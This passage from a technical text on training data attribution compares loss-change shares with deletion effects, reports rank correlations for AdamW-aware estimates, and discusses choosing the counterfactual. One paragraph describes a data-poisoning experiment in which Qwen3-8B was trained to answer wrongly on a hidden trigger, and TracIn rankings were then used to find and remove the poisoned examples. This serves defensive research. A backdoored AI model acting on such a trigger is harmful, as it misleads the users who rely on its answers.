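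An example's share of the loss change can differ from the effect of deleting it, and either can be zero when the other is not. Suppose a training set consists of two copies of one example, and training lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0. Each copy gets a share of −0.25, but deleting one would make no difference, since the other would train the model just as well. Zero is the right answer for someone deciding which data to discard, although Pruthi and colleagues treat it as a weakness of measuring by deletion. In the step with curvature, example 2 has a share of zero, yet leaving it out makes the loss fall by 0.03 instead of 0.04.

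Later training also changes the effect of removing an example. If the removal shifts a weight slightly, and the loss has curvature h along that weight, each later step of gradient descent multiplies the shift by 1 − ηh. When ηh is 0.1, 12% of the shift is left after 20 steps, while the example's share on its own step stays the same.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested estimates of this effect against retraining. They left one example out of one update, kept the rest of the batch sequence the same, and measured the change in final validation loss. They compared this change with two estimates that follow the resulting shift in the parameters through every later step. All the models were trained with AdamW, but one estimate assumes SGD. The other also tracks the shift in AdamW's running averages. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation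 between each estimate and the retraining results, at the highest and lowest learning rates reported for each model.

| Model | Learning rate | Estimate assuming SGD | Estimate for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected, digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
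| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimiser helped every time, but the learning rate mattered at least as much. For the digit classifiers, even the better estimate was close to useless at Adam's suggested learning rate of 0.001. The high correlations at 0.00001 are less impressive than they look, because these classifiers trained for fewer than 100 steps, and 100 steps at that rate move a weight by only about 0.001.

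Most of the remaining error came from assuming that the final parameters respond linearly to the removal. This error builds up over the training steps after the removal. For examples used just before training ended, the AdamW estimate ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on the digit classifiers. When Deng and colleagues used the estimates to select training data, the best number of steps to look ahead was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

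### Choosing the counterfactual

An accurate estimate of influence can still measure the wrong effect. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about a training example's influence must specify which behaviour to measure, what to change about the example, and how the model trains after the change. They tested this on a logistic regression model for photographs of clothing, which is simple enough to compute the effects accurately.

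Rankings based on one extra training step and on five extra steps nearly agreed, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.957. But the one-step ranking had a coefficient of only 0.043 with a ranking based on the estimated effect of training to a new optimum. Measuring the correct class's raw score instead of the loss lowered the agreement to 0.408. These gaps come from measuring different quantities, not from approximation error.

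Li and colleagues also prove that two measures of behaviour give the same ranking of exact effects if one always rises with the other. This is not guaranteed for shares added up along a path. If one example raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 and another later raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, the later one contributes more when measured by probability (0.4 against 0.1) but less when measured by loss (0.59 nats against 0.69).

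The choice of what to measure also matters in practice. Li and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer when the prompt contained a hidden trigger. They scored TracIn's ranking by average precision, where 1 is perfect and random ranking gave about 0.1. TracIn scored 0.481 using the loss on the whole response and 0.872 using the raw score of the answer token. Retraining without the top 10% of examples in the second ranking cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to 5%, about the same as removing the 500 harmful examples directly. So a sum along the training path can guide an intervention, at least when many examples push the model in the same direction. The experiments with frozen layers gave less reliable results.

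### Errors that parameter shares have in common

| Source of error | Shares of examples | Shares of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature within a step | Affected | Affected |
| Gaps between checkpoints | Affected | Affected |
| Estimating an average loss from a sample | Affected | Affected |
| Assuming SGD when Adam trained the model | Affected | Not affected if the movement is recorded |
| Adam's shared denominator | Affected | Not affected |
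| Assuming a linear response to a removal | Only in estimates of removal | Only in predictions about freezing |

Parameter shares avoid the optimiser errors because LCA uses each parameter's recorded movement and doesn't have to trace that movement to particular examples. Computing more gradients along each step reduces the curvature error for both kinds of share. It doesn't reduce the error that Deng and colleagues found over long stretches of training, because that error concerns a path the optimiser never took. Predicting the effect of freezing a parameter early in training from LCA shares would be subject to the same kind of error.
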